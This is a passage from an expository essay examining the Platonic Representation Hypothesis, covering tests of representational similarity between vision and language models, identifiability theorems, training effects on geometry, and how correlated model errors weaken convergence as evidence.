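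The most recent of the four studies, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), argues that the others seem to conflict partly because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test in the paper requires exact agreement on all distances. Successively weaker tests require agreement on the order of all distances from shortest to longest, on the order of distances from each item to the others, and on each item's k nearest neighbours. Another test compares spanning trees, which are determined by the order of all distances. Spanning trees and neighbour sets don't determine each other, so neither of those two tests is stronger than the other.

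For example, if one model's distances were all the squares of another's, the two would have identical neighbours and trees, but their CKA could be well below 1. According to Shi and colleagues, Huh and colleagues' theory implies agreement at the top of this ordering, but their evidence came from near the bottom.

Such a stretching explains little of the mismatch between real vision and language models. Shi and colleagues fitted curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's, for 136 pairs of models. Allowing any curve that never decreases, instead of only a straight line, typically explained a further 0.1 per cent of the discrepancy or less. Most of the remaining mismatch therefore comes from real differences in how far apart the models place particular items, which fits the weak results for distances in the earlier studies.

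Shi and colleagues also found a problem with how Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA. The CKA from a random pairing depends on how many directions each layer's embeddings spread across, which varies between layers. After a shuffle, the search for the highest score tends to pick the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that matched best under the true pairing. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. Calibration gives 0.38 for the small model and 0.31 for the larger one, so a rising trend becomes a falling one, even though the larger model's threshold may come from a layer unrelated to its best match. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same in every layer.

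In four families of language models, Shi and colleagues measured how closely the highest CKA over all layers followed model size, as a rank correlation averaged over the vision models:

| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster with size than the threshold did. In the other families, the threshold grew at least as fast. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend also remained in a version of CKA that removes the chance level analytically. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

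Their evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion than this cautious one. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any of their trends to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed to −0.88. The trends also depended on how the embeddings were prepared. The usual procedure limits extreme values before scaling every embedding to the same length. With this procedure, the trends for the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the limit, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This result also weakens the case for convergence among neighbours, since neighbour overlap had seemed the most dependable score.

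One reply to Koepke and colleagues is that keeping k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, fixed makes the score test finer distinctions as the collection grows, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on subsets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, and the overlap between two vision models by about 14 per cent. Doubling had almost no effect on the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting values. When the ratio of k to the number of items was the same, k = 10 and k = 100 gave nearly equal scores.

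Koepke and colleagues agree that keeping k fixed tests finer structure as the collection grows, which explains why the test becomes harder. But both groups also found that a vision model and a language model do much worse on the harder test than two models of the same modality, and the change of scale doesn't explain that difference.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that spanning trees provide separate evidence of global agreement. Every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (provided no two distances are equal). In the vision model's tree for the six photographs, four of the five links are nearest-neighbour links, all except horse–car. In the real models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the tree links that a vision model and a language model shared. Tree overlap may therefore largely repeat the neighbour overlap for k = 1, which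 would explain why the tree scores and neighbour scores were so closely correlated.

Nearest-neighbour links make up 84 to 85 per cent of each tree, so the figure of 88 per cent is less damaging than it sounds. A better test is whether models share the remaining links, which join separate clusters. In at least 93 per cent of pairs of models, the two shared more of these links than expected by chance. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size, as it must to support a claim of convergence.

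### Which targets the shared structure fits

Vision and language models agree, well above chance, on which items belong to the same broad neighbourhoods. This agreement remains after calibration, and it holds in collections of very different sizes as long as each neighbourhood contains the same proportion of the items. The two kinds of model agree much less on an item's closest few neighbours, and less still on exact distances. Researchers still dispute whether the global arrangement of items converges, and how much any of this agreement will grow as models improve.

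A weaker shared structure fits more targets. In the earlier example of four towns with gaps of 10, 20 and 5 kilometres, the distances fit only domains with the same proportions, and only one of the 24 assignments. If two networks share only each item's nearest neighbour, the links pair Ashby with Barton and Corley with Denham. Any row of four towns whose middle gap is the widest has the same links, whether its gaps are 10, 20 and 5 or 1, 100 and 2. Eight of the 24 assignments preserve these links, because one can swap the towns within either pair and also exchange the two pairs.

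## Why would different learners arrive at the same structure?

Vision and language models agree on broad neighbourhoods. According to premise 3 of the argument from convergence, such agreement is due to a structure in the world. The rival explanations are shared data and shared inductive biases. Huh and colleagues support premise 3 with three informal hypotheses about training and one mathematical derivation.

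### Three pressures towards agreement

Training searches a class of functions F for the one with the lowest average loss on the data, often with a penalty for complexity:

f* = the f in F that minimises [average of L(f, x) over the data] + R(f).

Here L(f, x) measures how badly f does on example x, and R(f) is larger for more complicated functions. Huh and colleagues connect one hypothesis to each part of this formula.

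The *multitask scaling hypothesis* attributes convergence to the data and the loss. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. More data has the same effect, and a network that does well on a larger sample of reality is more likely to do well on the rest of it. Huh and colleagues count predicting text as many tasks at once, which would explain why general-purpose models converge.

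The *capacity hypothesis* concerns F. If a best representation exists, two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Larger networks can get closer to it, and therefore closer to each other.

However, a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, so capacity alone might lead to more disagreement. Huh and colleagues answer this worry with the *simplicity bias hypothesis*. Deep networks tend towards simple fits even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and the hypothesis is that this tendency grows stronger with size.

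Only the multitask hypothesis involves the world directly, because whether a representation solves a task depends partly on what the world is like, although people choose the tasks. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do many things well, and accept that a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

Capacity and a bias towards simplicity are properties of the learner. Greater capacity brings networks closer to whatever optimum the data and objective define, even if the data are badly biased. Two networks with the same bias towards simplicity could agree on a simple solution even in a complicated world. Huh and colleagues connect simplicity to the world through the idea that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. This connection is weak because simple laws of physics don't guarantee a simple way to sort photographs.

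### Hard tasks and minimal networks

The multitask hypothesis restates the contravariance principle of Cao and Yamins (2024), according to which an easy goal has many solutions and a hard one has comparatively few. Cao and Yamins did not define "hard". *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) defines it and proves versions of the principle.

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of its inputs, then passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit "used" if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer depends on its output. A task's difficulty for a layer is m, the smallest number of used units the layer needs for a network of that design to solve the task.

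Suppose two networks solve the same task, and at two consecutive layers a linear map plus a shift converts one network's sums exactly into the other's. Yamins and Nayebi prove that at least m units in the first network's earlier layer, where m is the difficulty, have counterparts in the second network with the same activity up to scale. If that layer has 100 units and the difficulty is 80, at least 80 units match. This is because ReLU puts a kink in a unit's response where its sum crosses zero, and a linear map can't erase the kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places.

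A further theorem assumes agreement at the last layer alone. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant, their units also match layer by layer back towards the input. The only exceptions are parameter settings that together have zero volume among all possible settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

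Real networks may not be minimal. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that deep networks are deliberately built with more parameters than they need. Larger networks have more room for redundant units, so the capacity that Huh and colleagues rely on may take networks further from the theorem's conditions. Yamins and Nayebi themselves say researchers still need to check whether minimality holds and whether training avoids the exceptional settings.

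Two networks can also have matching units but different representational geometry. If one network has five copies of a unit and another has one, the extra copies change the inner products between embeddings. The two similarity tables can differ greatly, and CKA can be low, even though every unit has a counterpart. Yamins and Nayebi therefore separate a core geometry, which the task constrains, from differences due to redundancy. Their theorems also concern networks that solve the same task on the same inputs, which a vision model and a language model do not.

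### From co-occurrence to a shared table

Huh and colleagues' derivation applies to different modalities. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of discrete events. Each event has exactly one observation in each modality, such as one image and one piece of text, and no two events share an observation. Two events co-occur if they fall within a certain time window.

The derivation concerns contrastive learners, which learn by telling two kinds of pairs apart. A positive pair consists of two observations from the same window. A negative pair consists of two observations drawn independently. The learner adjusts its embeddings f until the inner product f(a)·f(b) indicates how likely the pair (a, b) is to be positive. The argument then has four steps:

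1. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing (a, b) as a positive pair, P(a)P(b) its probability as a negative pair, and q the share of all pairs that are positive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that (a, b) is positive are qP(a, b) / [(1 − q)P(a)P(b)].
2. With the usual loss, the best possible learner outputs the logarithm of these odds, which is log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log[q / (1 − q)].
3. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they co-occur more often than chance and negative if they co-occur less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so at the optimum f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c, where c is a constant.
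4. Because each observation corresponds to exactly one event, two images co-occur exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do two texts. The PMI table is therefore the same for images, texts and events.

An image learner and a text learner therefore reach the same inner products, apart from the constant. Embeddings can't reproduce every possible PMI table, but Huh and colleagues show that they can reproduce one exactly if the co-occurrence probabilities are smooth enough.

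For example, suppose that a world has four events and that the positive pairs occur in these proportions, out of 64:

| | Gull | Wave | Lorry | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Wave | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Lorry | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Traffic light | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Each row adds up to 16, so each event has a probability of 16/64, or 1/4. If events were paired independently, every cell would contain 64 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 4 pairs. Using base-2 logarithms, the PMI is log(8/4) = 1 for gull with itself, log(6/4) = 0.58 for gull with wave, and log(1/4) = −2 for gull with lorry.

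The squared distance between two embeddings is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so the constant c cancels out. The squared distance from gull to wave is 1 + 1 − 2(0.58), or about 0.83. From gull to lorry it is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If each event has its own photograph and its own word, counting pairs of photographs gives the same table as counting pairs of words, with different labels. So the two learners will place gulls near waves and far from lorries, at the same distances.

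The derivation does not depend on what the events are. Huh and colleagues say an event can be the state of the world at some moment, or any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". They suggest that the second reading may be closer to Plato, since some scholars deny that the allegory of the cave involves a true world state. On that reading, the shared "reality" is just the joint distribution of the indices. The derivation therefore explains why two learners would share a table, but it doesn't identify what the table describes, because events, images and texts all fit equally well.

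Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and calculated the PMI between colours. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with a high PMI were close together. The result roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal perceived differences. Embeddings of 20 colour words from two language models also gave roughly this arrangement. Because the image test used pixel counts instead of a vision network, it supports the claim that co-occurrence in photographs reflects the structure of perceived colour, but does not show that vision networks learn this structure.

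### When an observation loses information

The fourth step fails if two events can produce the same observation. Suppose the photographs still distinguish gulls from waves, but the text uses the word "seaside" for both. The seaside row then combines two events and has a probability of 1/2. The word co-occurs with itself in 8 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 28 pairs out of 64, where chance would give 16, so its PMI with itself is log(28/16) = 0.81. Seaside and lorry co-occur in 2 pairs, where chance would give 8, so their PMI is still −2.

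The text learner now gives gull and wave the same embedding, while the image learner keeps them 0.83 apart in squared distance. The squared distance to lorry also differs slightly, at 5.81 for text and 6 for images. Both learners still separate seaside from traffic, but only the image learner separates gull from wave. Real vision and language models show a similar pattern, though lost information is only one possible cause.

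The proof also fails if observation is random, so that the same gull sometimes gets the caption "gull", sometimes "bird" and sometimes none. Huh and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that shared information limits the agreement in such cases, but they don't prove it.

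### What identical outputs determine

Contrastive learners are one case of a more general question, which is how far a network's outputs determine its embeddings. A representation is identifiable if the data and objective determine it, up to a stated class of transformations. Roeder and colleagues proved a result of this kind for models that assign a probability to each possible label y, given an input x, as follows:

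p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x) is the embedding of the input, g(y) is a vector for the label, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. This family includes many image classifiers, as well as language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

To see why the outputs constrain the embeddings, compare two labels A and B. The denominator cancels when we divide their probabilities, so

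log[p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)).

If another model (f′, g′) gives the same probabilities, then f′(x)·(g′(A) − g′(B)) must equal f(x)·(g(A) − g(B)). Suppose each embedding has M entries. Under Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition, there are M pairs of labels whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, which requires at least M + 1 labels. These pairs give M equations, and solving them yields f′(x) = Tf(x), where T is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. Two models with identical outputs therefore have the same embeddings up to a linear transformation. Language models usually have enough labels. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries per embedding.

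This is a strong result, but it does not determine the distances between embeddings or which ones are nearest neighbours. Suppose three items have the embeddings a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), so that b is nearest to a. If we multiply the first coordinate of every embedding by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every label vector by 3, the inner products between embeddings and label vectors stay the same, and so do the predictions. But b is now 3 units from a and c is still 2 units away, so c is now the nearest to a.

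The theorem also relates the two models only to each other, not to the world. Two models with identical outputs would have linearly equivalent embeddings even if both had learned the same mistakes.

### Recovering the sources of the data

Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover hidden variables, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, from observations alone. It assumes that an unknown nonlinear process turns these variables into the observations.

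Without further assumptions, learners cannot in general recover the hidden variables that produced their data. Suppose that two independent hidden variables follow the same bell curve, so that their values form a round cloud of points centred on zero. Rotating each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud looking exactly as before and its two coordinates still independent, but makes each new coordinate a nonlinear mixture of the original two. The new variables could therefore have produced the same data through a different process, and even unlimited data would not be enough to distinguish them from the originals.

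One solution is to use information about which observations go together. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that a contrastive learner can recover the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale. The proof assumes that the hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere and that no two points on it produce the same observation. It also assumes that if z is the hidden point behind one member of a positive pair, the probability of the other member's point z′ is proportional to exp(κ z·z′), so nearby points pair up more often. Finally, the learner must use a matching form of similarity, reach the minimum of its loss and have unlimited negative examples.

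Such transformations preserve all relative distances, so this conclusion is stronger than linear identifiability. It also fits Huh and colleagues' derivation. Since the hidden points are evenly spread, P(z′) is constant, and the PMI of two points is κ z·z′ plus a constant. In this special case, the PMI table therefore captures the geometry of the hidden variables.

Zimmermann and colleagues also report that recovery succeeded when the data violated some of these assumptions. They rendered images of a three-dimensional object, with shadows and varied lighting, and a contrastive learner could identify the factors behind the images. Their work is the best theoretical support for the idea that a learner can recover a structure in the world, but the result depends on how the data are paired. In contrastive learning on photographs, the positive pairs are often two altered versions of the same image,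 and engineers choose the alterations. If they pair a photograph with its recoloured copy, they train the learner to ignore colour. Two learners trained with the same alterations might therefore share a geometry that partly reflects the engineers' choice.

### Nearly identical outputs

Trained networks never have exactly identical outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that models with nearly identical outputs need not have nearly equivalent embeddings. They use the same family of models as Roeder and colleagues and measure the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. They construct pairs of models whose divergence is arbitrarily small but whose embeddings are far from linearly equivalent.

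Addition on a twelve-hour clock, a form of modular addition, is a simple example. A network receives two hours and must output their sum, so 9 and 5 give 2. Network A could place the embedding for each sum s on a circle, at an angle of 30 × s degrees, and point each hour's label vector in the matching direction. Network B could do the same with 150 × s degrees. B also gives every hour its own place on the circle, because 150 is 5 × 30, and 5 and 12 have no common factor greater than 1. In both networks, the label vector that best matches the embedding belongs to the correct hour.

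If the embeddings have length 1 and the label vectors have length 50, both networks give the correct hour a probability of about 99.75 per cent, and their losses are equal. But the neighbours of 1 are 12 and 2 on A's circle, and 6 and 8 on B's. The networks' neighbour overlap at k = 2 is therefore zero, and no linear map converts one arrangement into the other. Their predictions differ only in how the remaining 0.25 per cent is divided among the wrong answers, and lengthening the label vectors makes that difference arbitrarily small.

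The two networks might also use different methods in earlier layers. One could turn each input hour into an angle and add the angles. The other could store all 144 sums as a table, with the codes for the twelve hours equally far apart. We could not tell from their answers which method each network used. According to Nielsen and colleagues, identifiability for these intermediate layers is an open problem.

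In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18, and the divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 for linearly equivalent embeddings, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one run, the cluster of truck images lay between the automobiles and the ships, while in another it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the embeddings was only 0.55. The embeddings had just two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes, so larger embeddings may not vary as much. The experiment shows that similar performance can come with different embeddings, but it isn't a direct instance of the theorem because the networks' output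 probabilities were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, and models that are close by this measure are guaranteed to have similar embeddings. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so labels too unlikely to affect the divergence much can still affect this distance. The two clock networks are far apart by this measure. But the guarantee is too loose to be informative about the CIFAR-10 models.

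Nielsen and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task with simple two-dimensional inputs, using layers from 16 to 256 units wide and twenty random starting points for each width. Wider networks had outputs closer to one another by the stricter measure, and more similar embeddings. This supports the capacity hypothesis. Because agreement increased while the data stayed the same, the researchers suggest that the inductive biases of larger networks may be responsible.

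### How the training method sets distances

Shi and colleagues also proved two theorems about training. One concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses each input x into a shorter list of numbers, Ex, and reconstructs it as WEx, where E and W are matrices. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The task therefore doesn't determine the geometry of the compressed lists, just as predictions didn't determine it in the example with a, b and c.

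In idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, the quantity EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its random initial value throughout training. Two runs with different starting points therefore end with different geometries, no matter how much data they receive. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, removes this effect, and all the best solutions then have the same geometry.

Experiments with this autoencoder confirmed the main predictions. Shi and colleagues compared 48 pairs of runs trained without weight decay at each of several sample sizes, and 500 pairs in the limit of infinite data. No pair met their thresholds for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Under every training method, however, runs with enough data reliably agreed on which directions of variation the compressed lists preserved. In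 this model, then, the data determine which directions a learner keeps, and the training method determines their relative lengths.

The results for more realistic networks were mixed. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a larger collection of images similar to CIFAR-10. As predicted, weight decay removed the extra disagreement about distances in the coordinates they studied. They also predicted that networks trained without weight decay would not reliably share neighbours, but all 96 pairs did when trained on 250,000 images. The freedom that exists in theory may therefore affect neighbours less in practice.

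Their other theorem compares two contrastive objectives. InfoNCE leads to the PMI table in Huh and colleagues' derivation, while the spectral contrastive loss leads to the ratios P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) without the logarithm. In the example with the gulls, the spectral learner's inner products are 2, 1.5 and 0.25, while the InfoNCE learner's are 1, 0.58 and −2, each plus a constant. The squared distance from gull to wave is then 1 and from gull to lorry 3.5 for the spectral learner, compared with 0.83 and 6 for the InfoNCE learner. Both learners place the lorry further from the gull than the wave is, but by different amounts.

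Shi and colleagues proved that, in an idealised world with a finite number of items, the two learners come to agree exactly on the order of all distances as their samples grow, although the distances themselves continue to differ. In a simulation with eight test items, none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed on the complete order with up to 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), but 94 did with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion).

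The prediction failed for networks trained on CIFAR-5m. With 500,000 images, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of networks trained with different objectives. As with the vision and language models, stretching explained little of the mismatch in distances, since the best increasing curve removed only about 15 per cent of the mismatch left after a straight-line fit. Huh and colleagues expect learners with different objectives to converge when those objectives have similar optima, but these results show that even two closely related objectives may not be similar enough.

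Both theorems give reason not to attribute every shared distance to the world. Two runs on the same data can learn different distances, and adding a penalty can make those distances agree without adding any information about the world. But a penalty can only select among solutions that fit the data, and the autoencoder's shared directions come from the data.

### Good performance with a disorganised interior

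Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, dispute the more basic assumption that a network's internal representations improve as it grows. They call this belief "representational optimism" and cite the work of Huh and colleagues among its sources. They propose instead the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the usual training methods tend to produce fractured representations, in which what should be a single function is split into separate, redundant pieces. These pieces also become entangled with pieces of other functions, so behaviours that should be independent interfere with one another.

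One network might recognise left-facing and right-facing gulls with a single component, while another uses two unrelated components. Both could label ordinary photographs correctly. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that defects like the second network's are largely invisible when we test networks only on the kind of data they normally receive. Two representations can be equivalent on those data and still differ under intervention, meaning a deliberate change to part of the process that generates the data.

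If the hypothesis is true of large networks, they are not minimal in Yamins and Nayebi's sense, so the theorems about hard tasks do not apply to them. Agreement between networks would not refute the hypothesis, because networks trained by the same method might fracture the same functions in similar ways. Their embeddings would then match even though none of them had separated the factors that vary independently in the world.

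## How much independent evidence do separately trained models provide?

Premise 2 of the argument from convergence says that the models are independent enough of one another for their agreement to need explaining. Each network has its own starting values and its own training run, but this doesn't guarantee that the models provide independent evidence. If two newspapers print the same agency report, the second adds no evidence to the first.

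### Why agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning robustness. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. If a tape measure and a laser give the same length for a wall, the wall is probably that length, because the two instruments go wrong in different ways.

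The biologist Richard Levins had applied similar reasoning to mathematical models in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The lies are the false simplifications that every model contains, and any single result might depend on them. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. If they all lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model.

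The benefit disappears if the false assumptions are not independent. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a second derivation adds nothing if both derivations need the same false content to reach the result. For example, two tape measures from a factory that prints its centimetres too short will give the same wrong length for a wall.

Hans Reichenbach's common-cause principle is a way to infer a common source from agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals but almost always together, which suggests a common source. More generally, if events A and B occur together more often than chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), and neither causes the other, then under the principle they have a common cause C, and they are independent once we know whether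 C is present. According to the entry, the principle does not appear to be universally valid.

Suppose that a structure has an even chance of being in the world. Each of two networks shows it with probability 0.9 if it is there and 0.3 if it isn't, and the networks are independent in either case. Overall, each network shows the structure 60 per cent of the time. If they were also independent overall, both would show it 36 per cent of the time, but both show it 45 per cent of the time (the average of 0.81 and 0.09). The argument from convergence depends on this correlation, which arises only because both networks are affected by whether the structure is in the world.

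However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a factor can satisfy Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. So even if a structure in the world could account for the models' agreement, something else might have produced it.

### From 243 to 3

Suppose five models all place gulls closer to waves than to lorries. As before, we assume for illustration that each model shows this structure with probability 0.9 if the structure is in the world and 0.3 if it isn't. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the structure is in the world divided by its probability if it isn't. For one model, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3.

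If the five models are independent given the state of the world, their probabilities multiply, and the ratio is 0.9⁵/0.3⁵ = 3⁵ = 243. If they are perfectly dependent, so that either all five show the structure or none does, the ratio is only 3.

Someone who initially gives the structure a 10 per cent chance of being in the world has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 243 gives 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent, while multiplying them by 3 gives only 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

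Partial dependence can be surprisingly damaging. Suppose that there is some chance that a common influence makes all five models do the same thing, and that they are otherwise independent:

| Chance of a common influence | All five agree, structure in world | All five agree, structure not in world | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.0024 | 243 |
| 1% | 0.594 | 0.0054 | 110 |
| 10% | 0.621 | 0.0322 | 19 |
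| 50% | 0.745 | 0.1512 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.3000 | 3 |

A 10 per cent chance of a common influence reduces the ratio from 243 to 19. Five independent errors hardly ever coincide, so even a rare common influence accounts for most of the cases in which all five models are wrong.

In this table, the chance of a common influence equals the correlation between any two models once the state of the world is fixed. But pairwise correlation alone does not determine the ratio. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each language model's errors as the result of a hidden factor shared by all the models plus noise specific to each. In a simple version, the factor takes two values equally often. Depending on its value, every model's probability of showing the structure is 0.995 or 0.805 if the structure is in the world, and 0.445 or 0.155 if it isn't. The averages are still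 0.9 and 0.3, and the correlation between any two models is 0.1, as in the 10 per cent row. Yet the ratio is about 75 instead of 19, because the factor makes agreement more likely without guaranteeing it.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, similarly proves that two groups of models can have the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model fails at once. Chen also tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times the rate that a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on so few problems, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can make a large group of models look more independent than it is.

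### What current models have in common

Large models often learn from overlapping parts of the web. Huh and colleagues count this overlap in favour of convergence under their multitask hypothesis, but it weakens premise 2 because the same peculiarity of the web can enter every model's training. For example, gulls feed at rubbish tips as well as by the sea, but if people mostly photograph and describe them by the sea, models trained on the web will tend to associate gulls with the sea.

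Many models also share the same basic design, the transformer. Some are connected more directly, because developers often build new systems on top of an existing trained model and increasingly train on other models' outputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain that language models are appealing as annotators because they can label data cheaply, whereas human annotations are slow and expensive to collect. A model trained on such labels can inherit the labeling model's mistakes without being trained on the data that caused them.

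Developers also compare models on many of the same benchmarks and tend to abandon designs that score badly, so the surviving models would resemble one another even if their training data did not overlap. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim to build systems that mimic human reasoning, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also mention the "hardware lottery", in which a design succeeds partly because it suits the available computers. A shared bias towards simple solutions may also make models more alike.

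### Shared mistakes

It is hard to tell from such a list how dependent the models are, but their shared mistakes give a rough measure. The facts can explain why two models give the same correct answer, but if they give the same wrong answer, the explanation must involve something else, such as their data, their learning biases or a misleading question. The measure is rough because models can give the same answers with different representational geometries, as the two clock networks did.

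Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13 and 33 per cent. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models even after controlling for these factors.

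Company names were a poor guide to whether models were independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, which a model picks with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 when it errs. When two independent models both err, they would pick the same wrong answer 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5 per cent of the time. Some of the 60 per cent agreement could therefore come from how the questions are written.

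Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models make the same errors, after correcting for wrong answers that tempt many models. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would coincide by chance. They also collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar two models' replies were by how well a file compressor could shorten them together. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared error averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar replies and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more than chance would predict. The correction may hide some dependence between models, because it counts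 a wrong answer that tempts every model as chance.

Goel and colleagues studied how shared error changes with capability. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, to limit the effect of one model learning from another. Their score, which measures how much two models' answers agree beyond what would be expected from independent models of the same accuracy, rose strongly with capability. Harder questions accounted for little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that replacing the transformer with Mamba, a different design, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

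This trend bears on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because, if models agreed more only because they were getting closer to the facts, we would expect their remaining mistakes to become no more alike. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they may be approaching both reality and a common set of misconceptions. That is consistent with the data, but it would mean that some of the growing agreement comes from a source other than the facts.

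Studies of other tasks also found strong correlations:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their patterns of right and wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across families. By the study's measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.
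- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others.

The last figure shows how little an extra model can add to an average. If n estimates have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates would. Thirty estimates with a correlation of 0.59 are therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. This number can't simply replace the exponent 5 in the earlier calculation, because that calculation counts models that show a structure instead of averaging estimates.

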